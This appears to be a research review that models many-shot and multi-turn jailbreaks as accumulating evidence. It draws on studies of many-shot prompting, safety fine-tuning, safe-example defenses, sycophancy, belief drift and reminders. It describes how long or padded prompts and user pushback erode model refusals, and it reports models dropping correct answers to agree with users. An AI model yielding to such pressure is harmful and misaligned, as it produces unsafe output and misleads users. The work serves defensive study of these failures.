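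On the Llama models, harmless exchanges raised the failure rate at least as much as harmful ones, and meaningless text raised it about as much as harmful examples did. The length of the text mattered more than the number of examples. Prompts with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples in the same number of tokens had similar effects. The failure rate typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. The belief model cannot produce this fall, because γN^(1−α) only increases with N.

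Most of these experiments began with an instruction that already pushed the model toward unsafe behavior. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to something else in the prompt, rather than itself pushing them toward unsafe behavior. Models also generally work less well near the end of the context window. Arora and colleagues noticed this in many models and excluded the last tenth of the window from their fits.

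The belief model can explain the effect of answered harmless questions more easily than that of placeholder text. A long series of answered questions might support the hypothesis that the assistant answers whatever it receives, and Kim and colleagues suggest something similar. The harmless examples that lowered failure rates for Zhang and colleagues were meant to reinforce safe behavior, for instance through refusals. "Harmless" can therefore describe either a refusal or an answer to an innocent request, and the two may have opposite effects. Placeholder text is neither, so the belief model would need a separate term for length to explain its effect.

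The narrower claim that text works through what it implies about a persona or task can be tested, and it partly fails for very long prompts. Counting filler as evidence whenever it raises the odds of unsafe behavior would avoid this problem, but then no result of this kind could contradict the account. Length is less of a concern in the persona experiments, because 128 short questions and answers fill only a small part of a modern context window. But all their examples pointed toward the persona, so length and evidence increased together. A drift rate measured against filler of the same length would be more convincing than one measured against an empty prompt.

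Anil and colleagues found that drawing examples from mixed topics was decisive, and Zhang and colleagues found that it helped, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that their result differs because their examples came from public datasets that may have been in the models' training data. If familiar examples add less, drift rates depend on the novelty of the examples as well as their number and length.

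### Belief changes without an adversary

Long contexts can also change what a model says when nobody is trying to obtain anything harmful. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas, safety questions and politics both before and after an activity. In some activities, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read long documents or researched a topic, with no instruction to change its mind.

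After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Two models had disagreed on each of the safety questions, so at least some of the models may have started close to the boundary, where a little evidence is enough to change an answer. Reading had weaker effects, changing 27.2% of Grok 4's answers on political questions and 13.5% of GPT-5's. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers, which also suggests that few of them change just because someone asks twice.

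Under persuasion, the models' stated positions moved in the first few rounds and then leveled off, but their behavior, measured by the actions they chose in tasks with a moral or political side, kept changing up to the tenth round. A drift rate estimated only from stated positions would miss the later changes in behavior. Actions matter more than stated positions for safety, at least for agents that use tools.

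Reading showed a similar split. Models generally changed more the longer they read conservative texts, from 5,000 tokens up to 80,000, while any change from progressive texts usually came early. The models mostly held progressive positions at the start, so they had less room to move in that direction. Because the same amount of evidence can change different numbers of answers when the starting points differ, comparisons of drift rates should use log-odds where available.

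Geng and colleagues then tested whether the relevant sentences were responsible. For each political topic, they found the sentences in the reading that were closest to it in meaning and masked up to 200 of them. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, both with no sentences masked and with 200 masked. When it saw only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed its answer in 76.7% of cases, and with the 50 most relevant the figure was again 90%. With progressive texts and with DeepSeek-V3.1, the results varied without a clear pattern. Each condition had only about 30 cases, and similarity in meaning is a crude measure of relevance, so the masking surely missed some relevant material. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a model in which each sentence adds a separate amount. A book's general outlook may influence the answers more than anything it says about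 the topic. Much of the evidence would then be redundant, and removing any one part of it would change little.

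## Starting point: what safety training and instructions change

Some defenses make a model start further from unsafe behavior, and others make each example count for less. A many-shot curve can show the difference. If the floor K is zero, the power law that Anil and colleagues fitted becomes a straight line in logarithms:

log(−log P) = log C − α·log n.

The intercept, log C, shows how improbable the harmful response is at the start, and the slope, −α, shows how quickly further examples change that. (Strictly, log C is the value after one example, since the formula has no value at zero.)

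The probability of a response reaches 50% after (C/0.69)^(1/α) examples. With C = 9.2 and α = 0.5, the probability is 1% after 4 examples and 50% after about 180. Doubling C raises the number needed for 50% to about 700, and halving α instead raises it to about 31,000. If α is zero and C is still 9.2, the probability stays at 0.01% however long the prompt is.

For any positive α, a finite number of examples is enough to produce failure, so if the context can grow without limit, a higher intercept only postpones it. Postponing failure may be enough for a model with a short context window, but context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, according to Anil and colleagues. Another manipulation can also undo the gain. If it halved C, the 180 examples would fall to 45. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with a different manipulation, the failure rate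 rose at every length they tried.

A higher intercept differs somewhat from a lower starting point. Raising C lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every length when the harmful response is nearly certain, but when the response is improbable, it also increases what each example adds. In the calculation above, going from 4 to 16 examples adds 2.3 to the log-probability, or 4.6 if C doubles. In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, lowering the prior doesn't change what each example adds, but it makes the line look flatter. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5 in their formula, moving b from −6 to −8 changes the slope between 4 and 16 examples from −0.46 to −0.29. A flatter line is therefore good evidence of weaker examples only if the intercept has hardly moved.

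### Ordinary and targeted safety training

Anil and colleagues followed the curve through two standard stages of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce good replies, and in reinforcement learning it learns to produce replies that score well with a model of human preferences. Both stages raised the intercept and neither reduced the exponent. Harmful replies became less likely without examples, but adding examples still made them more likely. (One figure caption has the intercept falling. The plotted quantity is a negative log-probability, which rises as a response becomes less likely, so the main text, where the intercept rises, is right.)

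The researchers then trained models directly against many-shot prompts. In the supervised version, they taught a model to give harmless replies after up to ten harmful examples and tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model on similar prompts in place of the usual harmlessness training. Again the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the reinforcement learning mix. Raising the floor K would also have given lasting protection, but it did not shift significantly.

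One slope did fall to about zero after enough targeted training. Examples of harmless replies no longer made harmless replies more likely, presumably because the model already gave them about as often as it could.

### Suppressing a behavior and restoring it with examples

Arora and colleagues designed their Bayesian law to estimate the starting point and the learning rate separately. Suppose that a model weighs an unwanted task against an alternative, with prior probabilities ρ and ρ′. An example of the unwanted task has probability q under that task and q′ under the alternative. After n examples,

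log-odds of the unwanted task = log(ρ/ρ′) + k·n·log(q/q′).

The coefficient k is the learning efficiency, which accounts for how much information the examples carry. The formula has a starting point and a constant drift rate. If q is twice q′, k is 1 and the prior odds are one in a thousand, the unwanted task reaches even odds after 10 examples. Either cutting the prior odds to one in a million or halving k raises the number to 20.

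They first tested the law on small models they trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came in equal shares from five random hidden Markov models, which emit symbols while moving through unseen states. The estimated priors were roughly equal, as they should be given the equal shares, and the estimated efficiency rose with example length. Both results are some evidence that the parameters measure what their names suggest.

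Next they fine-tuned the models on text from only one generator, with 1% to 100% as much data as in the original training. They then gave the models examples from each generator and measured how well they continued the pattern. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly shifted the prior toward the favored generator but left the models' knowledge of the other four largely intact, so examples could bring the suppressed patterns back. Beyond a certain amount of fine-tuning, which was higher for larger models, the prior abruptly concentrated on the favored generator. The main results are curves and fitted parameters rather than counts of how many examples restored each pattern.

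They repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. This training changed more than the prior. It reduced the probability the models gave to correct continuations for every generator, including the favored one, and all the formulas fit worse as training went on.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three personality tests. The tuned version had lower estimated priors for the unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples, the estimated probability of the unsafe task still approached 1 in both versions. The researchers conclude that alignment training reduced the prior without making the behavior harder to learn from context. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computing power, compared with the original training, to do more.

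This agrees with the power-law results, though the evidence comes from one pair of small models and relies on a law that fits no better than the alternatives. On the artificial data after supervised fine-tuning, the average error was 0.070 for the Bayesian law and 0.068 for a logistic curve with no prior. Separating the prior from efficiency therefore depends on assuming that the Bayesian law is right.

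### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) obtained a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, where they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained 8 to 65 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, followed by an appropriate final reply, and the model was trained only on that reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from context. They also tried input sanitization, in which the provider strips a user's message of the special markers that show who is speaking, so that a pasted dialogue looks less like the model's own conversation.

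The table shows their fitted lines with sanitization in place, before and after fine-tuning. The slopes are apparently per doubling of the number of examples. The second and third sets of harmful questions came from sources not used for the training data.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
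| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets and moved no intercept by more than 0.05. It also worked without sanitization, changing the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001. Sanitization alone flattened the slope for all three sets of harmful questions but left the slope for insults at −0.013.

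The replies themselves changed in the same way. Without examples, a judge model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rated 95% of the original model's replies to the first set appropriate and 98% of the fine-tuned model's. After 48 examples, the original model's rate fell to 56% while the fine-tuned model's stayed at 98%. For insults, the rates after 48 examples were 4% for the original model and 100% for the fine-tuned one. A test without examples would have missed nearly all of the benefit, as we would expect if training weakened the effect of each example.

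The length of the training prompts may explain why Anil and colleagues saw no such effect. They trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48. The flat slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery found therefore cover only lengths used in training. On their first set of harmful questions, the slope did not reach zero. They project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, which would need about four times its context window, so even this training would only postpone failure.

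The fine-tuning seems to have done little harm to ordinary learning from context. In one task the model had to work out from examples alone (up to 64) that it should label digits as odd or even, and the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests. However, in side-by-side comparisons of replies in long, harmless conversations, judge models preferred the original model's replies. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style that more varied training data could probably correct. Anil and colleagues had worried that many-shot prompts and ordinary learning from examples might share an internal mechanism, so that weakening one would damage the other. The labeling result is some evidence against this, but it comes from a single, simple task.

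Two other attempts to flatten the slope were less useful. Activation steering, which the belief model represents as a change in the prior, either had no effect or also disrupted the model's ordinary processing of context. Training the model on the harmful replies inside the prompt, as well as the final one, flattened the slope very well, but Ackerman and Panickssery judged it too dangerous to pursue because the model might also be learning the harmful behavior.

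### Safe examples: a lower start or opposing evidence?

Developers can also add safe examples to the prompt without changing the model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, built a store of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Software finds the entries most similar to each incoming message and places them before it in the prompt. When a new kind of manipulation appears, developers add some examples of it with safe replies. In tests on three small models, four safe examples matched to the manipulation brought the average failure rate below 10%.

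Safe examples helped much less when they did not match the manipulation. A fixed set reduced the average failure rate only from 53.4% to 40.6% against a manipulation it was not designed for, and the rate for Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. The need for a match suggests that safe examples act more like evidence about how to treat a particular kind of request. If they simply lowered the starting point, they should help about equally against every manipulation.

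Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that one safe example reduced failures more the later it appeared in prompts with 32 harmful ones. If each example just added a fixed amount to the log-odds of failure, its position wouldn't matter. Llama 3.1 8B failed 63.5% of the time without the safe example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The safe example therefore lowered the log-odds by 0.23 at the start, 0.86 in the middle and 3.68 at the end. Anil and colleagues likewise found that refusals placed before a prompt with 205 harmful examples reduced failures only from 61% to 54%, or by 0.29 in log-odds.

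So safe examples have the least effect in the position where they would most resemble a change of starting point. They look more like opposing evidence, with a weight that depends on how recently the model read them. However, the safe example at the end came after the harmful request, so the model's reply directly followed a refusal. A model that just kept refusing would also have a low failure rate. But it would refuse harmless requests too, and refusals on one test of harmless prompts rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. The retrieved examples of Chen, Wei and colleagues came before the request and still worked well, perhaps because no long series of harmful examples separated them from it.

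With the safe example at the end, failure rates stayed low from 32 to 256 harmful examples, at no more than 3.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The rates would look much the same whether the harmful examples had stopped adding evidence or the safe example was offsetting a fixed amount of it. Without the safe example, that model's failure rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over the same range, an increase of 0.84 in log-odds. With the safe example, the same increase would take a failure rate of 1.5% to 3.5%, which is easy to mistake for no change.

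Written instructions can have a larger effect than safe examples. In the same 205-example test, Anil and colleagues reduced failures from 61% to 2% by placing warnings before and after the prompt, though we can't tell from this result which warning mattered. A safe instruction also protected models from most of the long prompts that Kim and colleagues tried. An instruction can tell the model how to treat the text that follows, which a single refusal can't do. It might therefore reduce the weight of later examples as well as lower the starting point. Separating the two effects would require testing the same instruction at many prompt lengths.

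### Why the same pressure moves some answers more than others

The starting point also determines how many answers change when the evidence shifts by a given amount. Evidence adds up in log-odds, but most tests count answers, and the sigmoid converts log-odds into the probability of an answer. For a small shift in log-odds, this probability p changes by p(1 − p) times the shift, which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to the log-odds from different starting points.

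| Probability before | Probability after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |

The pressure is the same in every row. The change is largest when the starting point is somewhat below 50%, because the shift then crosses the steepest part of the curve.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in recent commercial models. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In the main experiment, models judged 240 short moral stories and then received one line of pushback. The control was the same conversation without that line, so the difference in how often models changed their answers measures the effect of the pushback. Huang and Zhang also asked each model about each story 21 times beforehand to measure how undecided it was.

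When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the effect was 39.7 percentage points larger on stories where the model was undecided (at least 4 of its 21 answers disagreed with the rest) than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. When the user mildly questioned the answer without taking a side, the difference was 36.5 points. The share of answers Claude Sonnet 5 changed rose by 91.7 points on the ten stories where it was undecided, but by only 17.5 points on those where it was consistent.

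A sigmoid alone can produce a contrast that large. A change of 91.7 points requires a push of at least 6.3 in log-odds. The same push would change 17.5% of answers on the consistent stories if the opposite answer started with a probability of about 0.04%. Huang and Zhang did not fit such a curve, and 21 identical answers are too few to confirm a probability that small, since they are compatible with anything up to about 13%. Pushback may also shift the log-odds more when a question is ambiguous, which would add to the effect of the sigmoid.

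Opinions could still sway a model that answered consistently. The models gave 21 identical answers on most stories, and these stories accounted for about half of the total effect for the three models that opinions moved most. An overall rate of changed answers therefore depends heavily on how many test questions lie near a model's point of indifference.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate a model's starting point from the user's influence on questions of fact. In their account, a model abandons a true answer only if the user's push exceeds the margin by which the model favored the truth, both measured in log-odds. The margin measures the starting point because the answer changes where the two options are equally likely. They found that instruction tuning made models more robust mainly by enlarging this margin, much as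 safety training mainly raised the intercept of the many-shot curve. However, the overall effect of instruction tuning on robustness reversed with model size, so it did not help every model.

Some differences between models cannot come from the starting point. Claude Opus 5 did not yield to pushback in the moral stories, even where it was undecided. If a distant starting point had been its only protection, it would have changed its answer on those stories. Which models moved most also depended on the kind of pushback. GPT-5 mini changed 38.1 points more of its answers after an opposing opinion and 4.7 points more after a mild challenge, while the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13.1 and 21.7. Each model started from the same answers to the same stories in both cases, so the two models must have weighted the two kinds of pushback differently.

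## Memory: whether earlier turns fade and whether order matters

In the simplest diffusion model, a piece of evidence has the same weight whenever it arrives. If x₀ is the starting point and eᵢ is what turn i adds, the total after n turns is

xₙ = x₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

This model sums the evidence from each turn, so reordering the turns doesn't change the total. It therefore cannot explain why the effect of safe examples depends on their position.

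Even with perfect memory, order can affect when a conversation fails. Suppose the threshold is 2 above the starting point and two messages are worth +3 and −3. The total returns to where it began in either order, but it passes the threshold only if the +3 comes first. To find out whether earlier turns fade, researchers should therefore compare final replies after the same messages in different orders, rather than the turn of first failure, which could depend on order even without fading.

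### A total that leaks

Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, proposed a model of human decisions called the "leaky, competing accumulator". Each response has its own running total of evidence, which gradually drains away and suppresses the other totals. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives the equations for two responses, where k is the rate of draining and w is the strength of the suppression. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between the totals drains at the rate k − w. If k is larger, old evidence fades. If k and w are equal, nothing fades and the difference follows a plain diffusion process. If w is larger, an early lead grows by itself, so the first evidence counts most.

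For a single total that changes in steps, *Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* uses a simpler equation. With a constant drift rate v, it becomes

xₜ = (1 − k)·xₜ₋₁ + v + noise.

The leak k is now the share of the total lost at each turn. With k = 0 this is ordinary accumulation, and with k = 1 only the latest turn counts. A message from n turns ago keeps (1 − k)ⁿ of its original weight. The amount lost per turn grows with the total until it equals the average gain per turn, v. The total then stays at v/k on average.

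In the earlier example, the drift rate was 0.5, the noise 1 and the distance to the threshold 4. Without a leak, the average total reaches the threshold at turn 8. With a leak of 25%, the average settles at 0.5/0.25 = 2, halfway to the threshold. Without noise, this conversation would never fail, however long it went on. With a leak of 10%, the average would settle at 5, above the threshold, and a conversation without noise would cross the threshold at turn 16. The table shows the share of conversations above the threshold at a given turn with noise included.

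| Turn | No leak | Leak of 10% | Leak of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 62% | 36% | 8% |
| 20 | 91% | 57% | 9% |
| 40 | 99% | 66% | 9% |

With the 25% leak, noise causes all failures. A conversation that has not yet failed has roughly a 4% chance of failing at each later turn, so about half of conversations fail at least once within twenty turns. Without a leak, about 94% do. Halving the noise would lower the share of conversations above the threshold at turn 40 from 9% to 0.4% with the 25% leak, but would prevent almost no failures without one. Making a model's behavior more consistent is therefore a much better defense if its memory leaks.

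A leak also makes the starting point's influence fade. In the example, only 6% of it remains after ten turns. The trained parameters act at every turn, so it is more natural to treat safety training as setting the resting level toward which the total falls back. Lowering that level by 2 would permanently lower the settled total by 2. If training set the starting point instead, its effect would wear off during a conversation. The system prompt is a better candidate for a starting point that fades, because it moves further from the latest message with every exchange.

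A learning curve could flatten because the accumulated evidence leaks away or because each new example adds less than the last. A pause in the evidence would distinguish these explanations. Suppose a user applies pressure for ten turns and then talks about something neutral for ten more. The total would fall during the neutral turns if it leaks, but would stay the same if later messages merely add less than earlier ones.

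### How much of a prior opinion survives one message

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured something close to a leak on questions with known answers. In one of their examples, a model must work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Before showing any such report, they recorded the log-probabilities that the model gave to the wrong answer and to the right one. The difference between the two is the prior margin, a form of log-odds. They then showed the wrong answer and measured the margin again. Their evidence-integration law is

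final margin = (1 + a) × prior margin + effect of the message.

The weight on the prior, 1 + a, is 1 for a Bayesian, because new evidence is added to the prior without shrinking it. In nine models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Since 1 + a corresponds to 1 − k, a single message would cause a leak of 35% to 80%. If a model favors the right answer by 5 in log-odds and the weight is 0.4, only 2 of the 5 remain after the message, so new evidence of just over 2 for the wrong answer is enough to make it more probable. A Bayesian would need evidence of more than 5.

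The weight on the prior margin also depended on the source of the wrong answer. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came from a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool, such as a calculator, and it was lower for the tool in every model. Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its prior margin after a user's sentence and none of it after a tool's output. If refusals behave the same way, an agent that reads many tool results could lose its initial tendency to refuse faster than a chat model talking to a user. Nobody appears to have measured this for refusals.

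If every message shrinks the existing margin by the same proportion, the prior has a weight of (1 + a)ⁿ after n messages. If 1 + a is 0.65, about 12% of the prior would remain after five messages, and if it is 0.20, practically none would. Repeated messages of equal strength would also soon add little. If 1 + a is 0.4, even an endless series would have only 1.67 times the effect of the first message, so a conversation that did not come close to failing in the first few turns would fail later only through noise or a stronger message.

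Kawada and Kellis tested the first step of this extrapolation with pairs of messages, so behavior after ten or twenty messages is still an extrapolation. The second message acted on the margin left by the first, which explained 39% to 74% of the variation in what the second message added. The original prior explained at most 5%. As predicted, a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later messages weighed more than earlier ones. The predicted size of the reduction was only roughly right. It was too large for seven models and too small for the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The models largely ignored a second message that was an exact copy of the first, which the fitted law did not predict.

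These numbers also shouldn't be treated as the leak of a conversation, because the loss comes from a message that proposes an answer. A turn about something else might cause less loss or none. A neutral message would be a good comparison, since any change to a prompt alters the log-probabilities somewhat. The weight also depends on the task. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles, so an estimate from arithmetic is a poor guide to how firmly the same model holds to a refusal.

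### Which turns count most

With a leak, the latest message should have the most weight, and the weight should fall by the same proportion with each step back. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) estimated these weights in *Counting on Thinking*, using conversations that showed the model one letter per turn. At the end, the model had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. Each occurrence of a target should count equally, so any unevenness in the weights is an error. The main version used sequences of 40 letters. The experimenters filled in the reply "wait" at every turn before the last, so the models' own comments could not influence the result.

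When seven models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence. The very first letters had slightly more than the middle ones, which had little. The models gave the right answer barely more probability than chance, and often less. When the same models could think before answering, the letters had almost equal influence and performance improved. In the reasoning texts that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them.

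So fading in a language model need not mean that information has been lost. All forty letters were in the text the model processed, and it could use them when it had room to recount. A person, by contrast, can rely only on memory once a stimulus has disappeared from the screen. Thinking might therefore change the model's leak without changing the evidence, which could help or harm safety. A model that reviews the whole conversation might notice a worrying remark from turn 3 that it would otherwise have neglected, but it would also give more weight to old pressure from the user.

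Practice did not have the same effect as thinking. In another experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without thinking, and learned after each game whether they had been right. As the games went on, the last letter had more influence, and the models became more confident but gave less probability to the correct answer. This is some evidence that recency grows as a conversation gets longer, although the models also had more feedback and experience in later games.

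The experiment tested only models that are small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token. Xue and colleagues do not claim to have found a running total inside the models. A direct answer might fail because the model forms no count, or because it forms one and doesn't use it. A leak alone cannot produce the small peak at the beginning, since it would give the first letter the least weight.

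Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a single safe example, which allows a rough check with safety behavior. Its effect on the log-odds of failure shrank by a factor of 4.3 when 16 harmful examples came after it instead of none, and by a further factor of 3.7 when 32 came after it. A constant leak of 8% or 9% per example would produce almost exactly these factors. The agreement may be partly luck, because they tested only three positions and the final one also placed the safe example after the harmful request.

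At that rate, refusals placed before 205 harmful examples should have no measurable effect, but Anil and colleagues found a small one. The comparison is loose because they used an older model and several refusals. Still, a small lasting influence from the opening text would also match the initial peak in the letter-counting experiment.

### Forgetful and stubborn models

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted a memory parameter that allows either recent or earlier evidence to have more weight. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The researchers calculated how much each result should have changed the player's beliefs and estimated how much weight it had in the player's later choices.

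The parameter, β, is zero for a player who weights all rounds equally. If β is positive, the player is forgetful, and a result from n rounds ago has the weight exp(−βn). With β = 0.2, a result from ten rounds ago counts 14% as much as a new one. If β is negative, the player is stubborn, and the first results count most. This covers the same range as Usher and McClelland's model, in which either draining or suppression can dominate.

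Language models had values both above and below zero. Those that performed well were near zero, as were the 46 human participants, who played 100 games each. Extended reasoning usually moved a model closer to zero from either side, making the weights more even, as in the letter-counting experiment. But a model answering without much reasoning may give earlier evidence too much weight, not only too little.

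In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the results favored button C until about round 11 and button A afterwards. With high reasoning effort, the model's activations moved from the region associated with C to the region associated with A shortly after the evidence changed, but they stayed near C with low effort. This is a single illustrative game, and the researchers describe the link as correlational, but it shows how a fitted memory parameter can lead to a prediction about a model's activations.

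In a conversation, an early refusal would keep protecting a stubborn model long after it had stopped influencing a forgetful one. An early concession would persist just as long in the stubborn model, and a reminder at turn 20 would have little effect on it. Guiomar and colleagues fitted β together with parameters for bias and decisiveness, which makes theirs one of the closest existing fits to an accumulation model. However, it has no threshold that ends the process, because the length of each game is fixed in advance. Estimates of β are also unreliable for models that choose almost at random.

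### The same evidence in a different order

Questions about order came up earlier in a debate over whether language models learn from examples as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the examples are like repeated flips of one coin, their order carries no information, so a Bayesian learner's predictions should not depend on it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and predicts the next one. It then generates the next 25 flips and predicts the one after those. The two predictions should be equal when averaged over many such continuations, because the generated flips contain no new information.

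Most of the models passed with continuations of 25 flips, GPT-4 being the main exception, but violations became more frequent with continuations of 100 flips. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a task with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The models are now old, but the design is still relevant to conversations. If a model's predictions change because of text it generated, its own replies can add evidence even when the user contributes nothing.

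Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tested order more directly. They revealed points on an unknown curve one at a time and asked models to predict the rest of the curve without reasoning first. The models' confidence fell and then recovered, and it fell earlier when the most informative points came first. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for such problems, ended in the same state whatever the order, but the language models could end with different predictions from the same set of points. Formulas that depend only on the number of examples, like those in the many-shot studies, don't account for these differences.

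The nearest evidence on safety failures comes from *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), which reports that failures in multi-turn manipulation depended more on how a conversation was organized than on matched increases in length or in the number of queries. A count of turns is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of accumulated evidence. The result does not establish that earlier turns fade, because organization can change what the messages contain as well as when they arrive. Messages with different contents would produce different totals of evidence even if each one kept its full weight.

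### Does the total settle?

A leaky total levels off, and Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that something similar happens when models depart from their assigned goals in long conversations. They measured the departure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They model the divergence at the next turn as the current divergence plus a systematic change and some noise, minus the effect of any reminder. If the systematic change is negative when divergence is high and positive when it is low, the divergence hovers around an equilibrium.

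They tested this in two settings. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns while instructions that conflicted with its original constraints grew stronger. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Divergence stayed within a band in both settings. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models, and a judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

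Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibrium by fitting a line that uses the current divergence to predict how much it will change by the next turn. The equilibrium is the level at which the predicted change is zero. A negative slope would mean that divergence returns toward that level. In the leaky equation, the slope is −k.

| Model | Slope without reminders | Slope with reminders | Equilibrium without reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
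|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −1.01 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −2.44 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

The paper describes a consistent downward shift under reminders, but the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose. The slopes are a bigger problem. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random number with a fixed average, nothing would carry over from one turn to the next, but a high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be −1. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of that. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders is below −2, which implies swings that grow from turn to turn, not a stable equilibrium.

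Eight turns also give only seven changes, and in a series that short, even a random walk with no pull toward any level tends to produce a clearly negative slope. The data therefore support only the claim that divergence did not keep growing over these conversations. They cannot distinguish a leaky total from no accumulation. The tasks were unrelated to safety, and distance from GPT-4.1 may not track the log-odds of unsafe behavior.

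### Reminders, summaries and fresh sessions

In an accumulation model, a reminder is evidence in the safe direction. Suppose it is worth −2 and the user's messages add 0.5 per turn. Without a leak, the reminder lowers every later total by 2 and delays failure by four turns on average. A reminder at turn 1 has the same effect on later totals as one at turn 6, provided the conversation has not failed by then. With a leak of 25% per turn, less than a third of the effect remains after four turns and only 6% after ten. A developer would then have to repeat the reminder, and giving it every four turns would offset the user's messages on average.

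*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two policies on a small scale, using nine simulated users who each had three conversations of twelve turns. One conversation had periodic grounding, one had a single safety instruction that framed the assistant's persona, and one had neither. Two language models scored how far the assistant had endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73).

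The difference between periodic grounding and the single instruction was only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favor of periodic grounding to 0.18 against it. If safety instructions faded rapidly, repeating them should have given a clear advantage by turn 12, so the result is mild evidence against rapid fading. However, 27 conversations are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the two interventions differed in wording as well as frequency. Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving the same instruction once or repeatedly and scoring each turn separately, since an effect that fades should be largest just after the instruction.

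Summaries are harder to classify because a summary that replaces the older part of a conversation removes some of the evidence and may restate the rest in a more prominent place. A summary that records the user's request but leaves out the model's reasons for refusing would make protective evidence fade faster than pressure. OpenAI's safety summaries, which preserve signs of distress, are meant to do the reverse. To represent either case, the accumulation model would need separate leaks for evidence toward unsafe behavior and evidence against it.

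Starting a fresh session removes everything that has accumulated, provided that no memory feature carries text over from the old one. Later messages are as strong and last as long as before, whereas a larger leak would make them fade sooner too. In the example without a leak, splitting twenty turns into four fresh sessions of five turns lowers the chance of at least one failure from about 94% to about 69%. The benefit is limited because each session has its own chance of failing, and a user who has learned from the first session may apply more pressure in the second.

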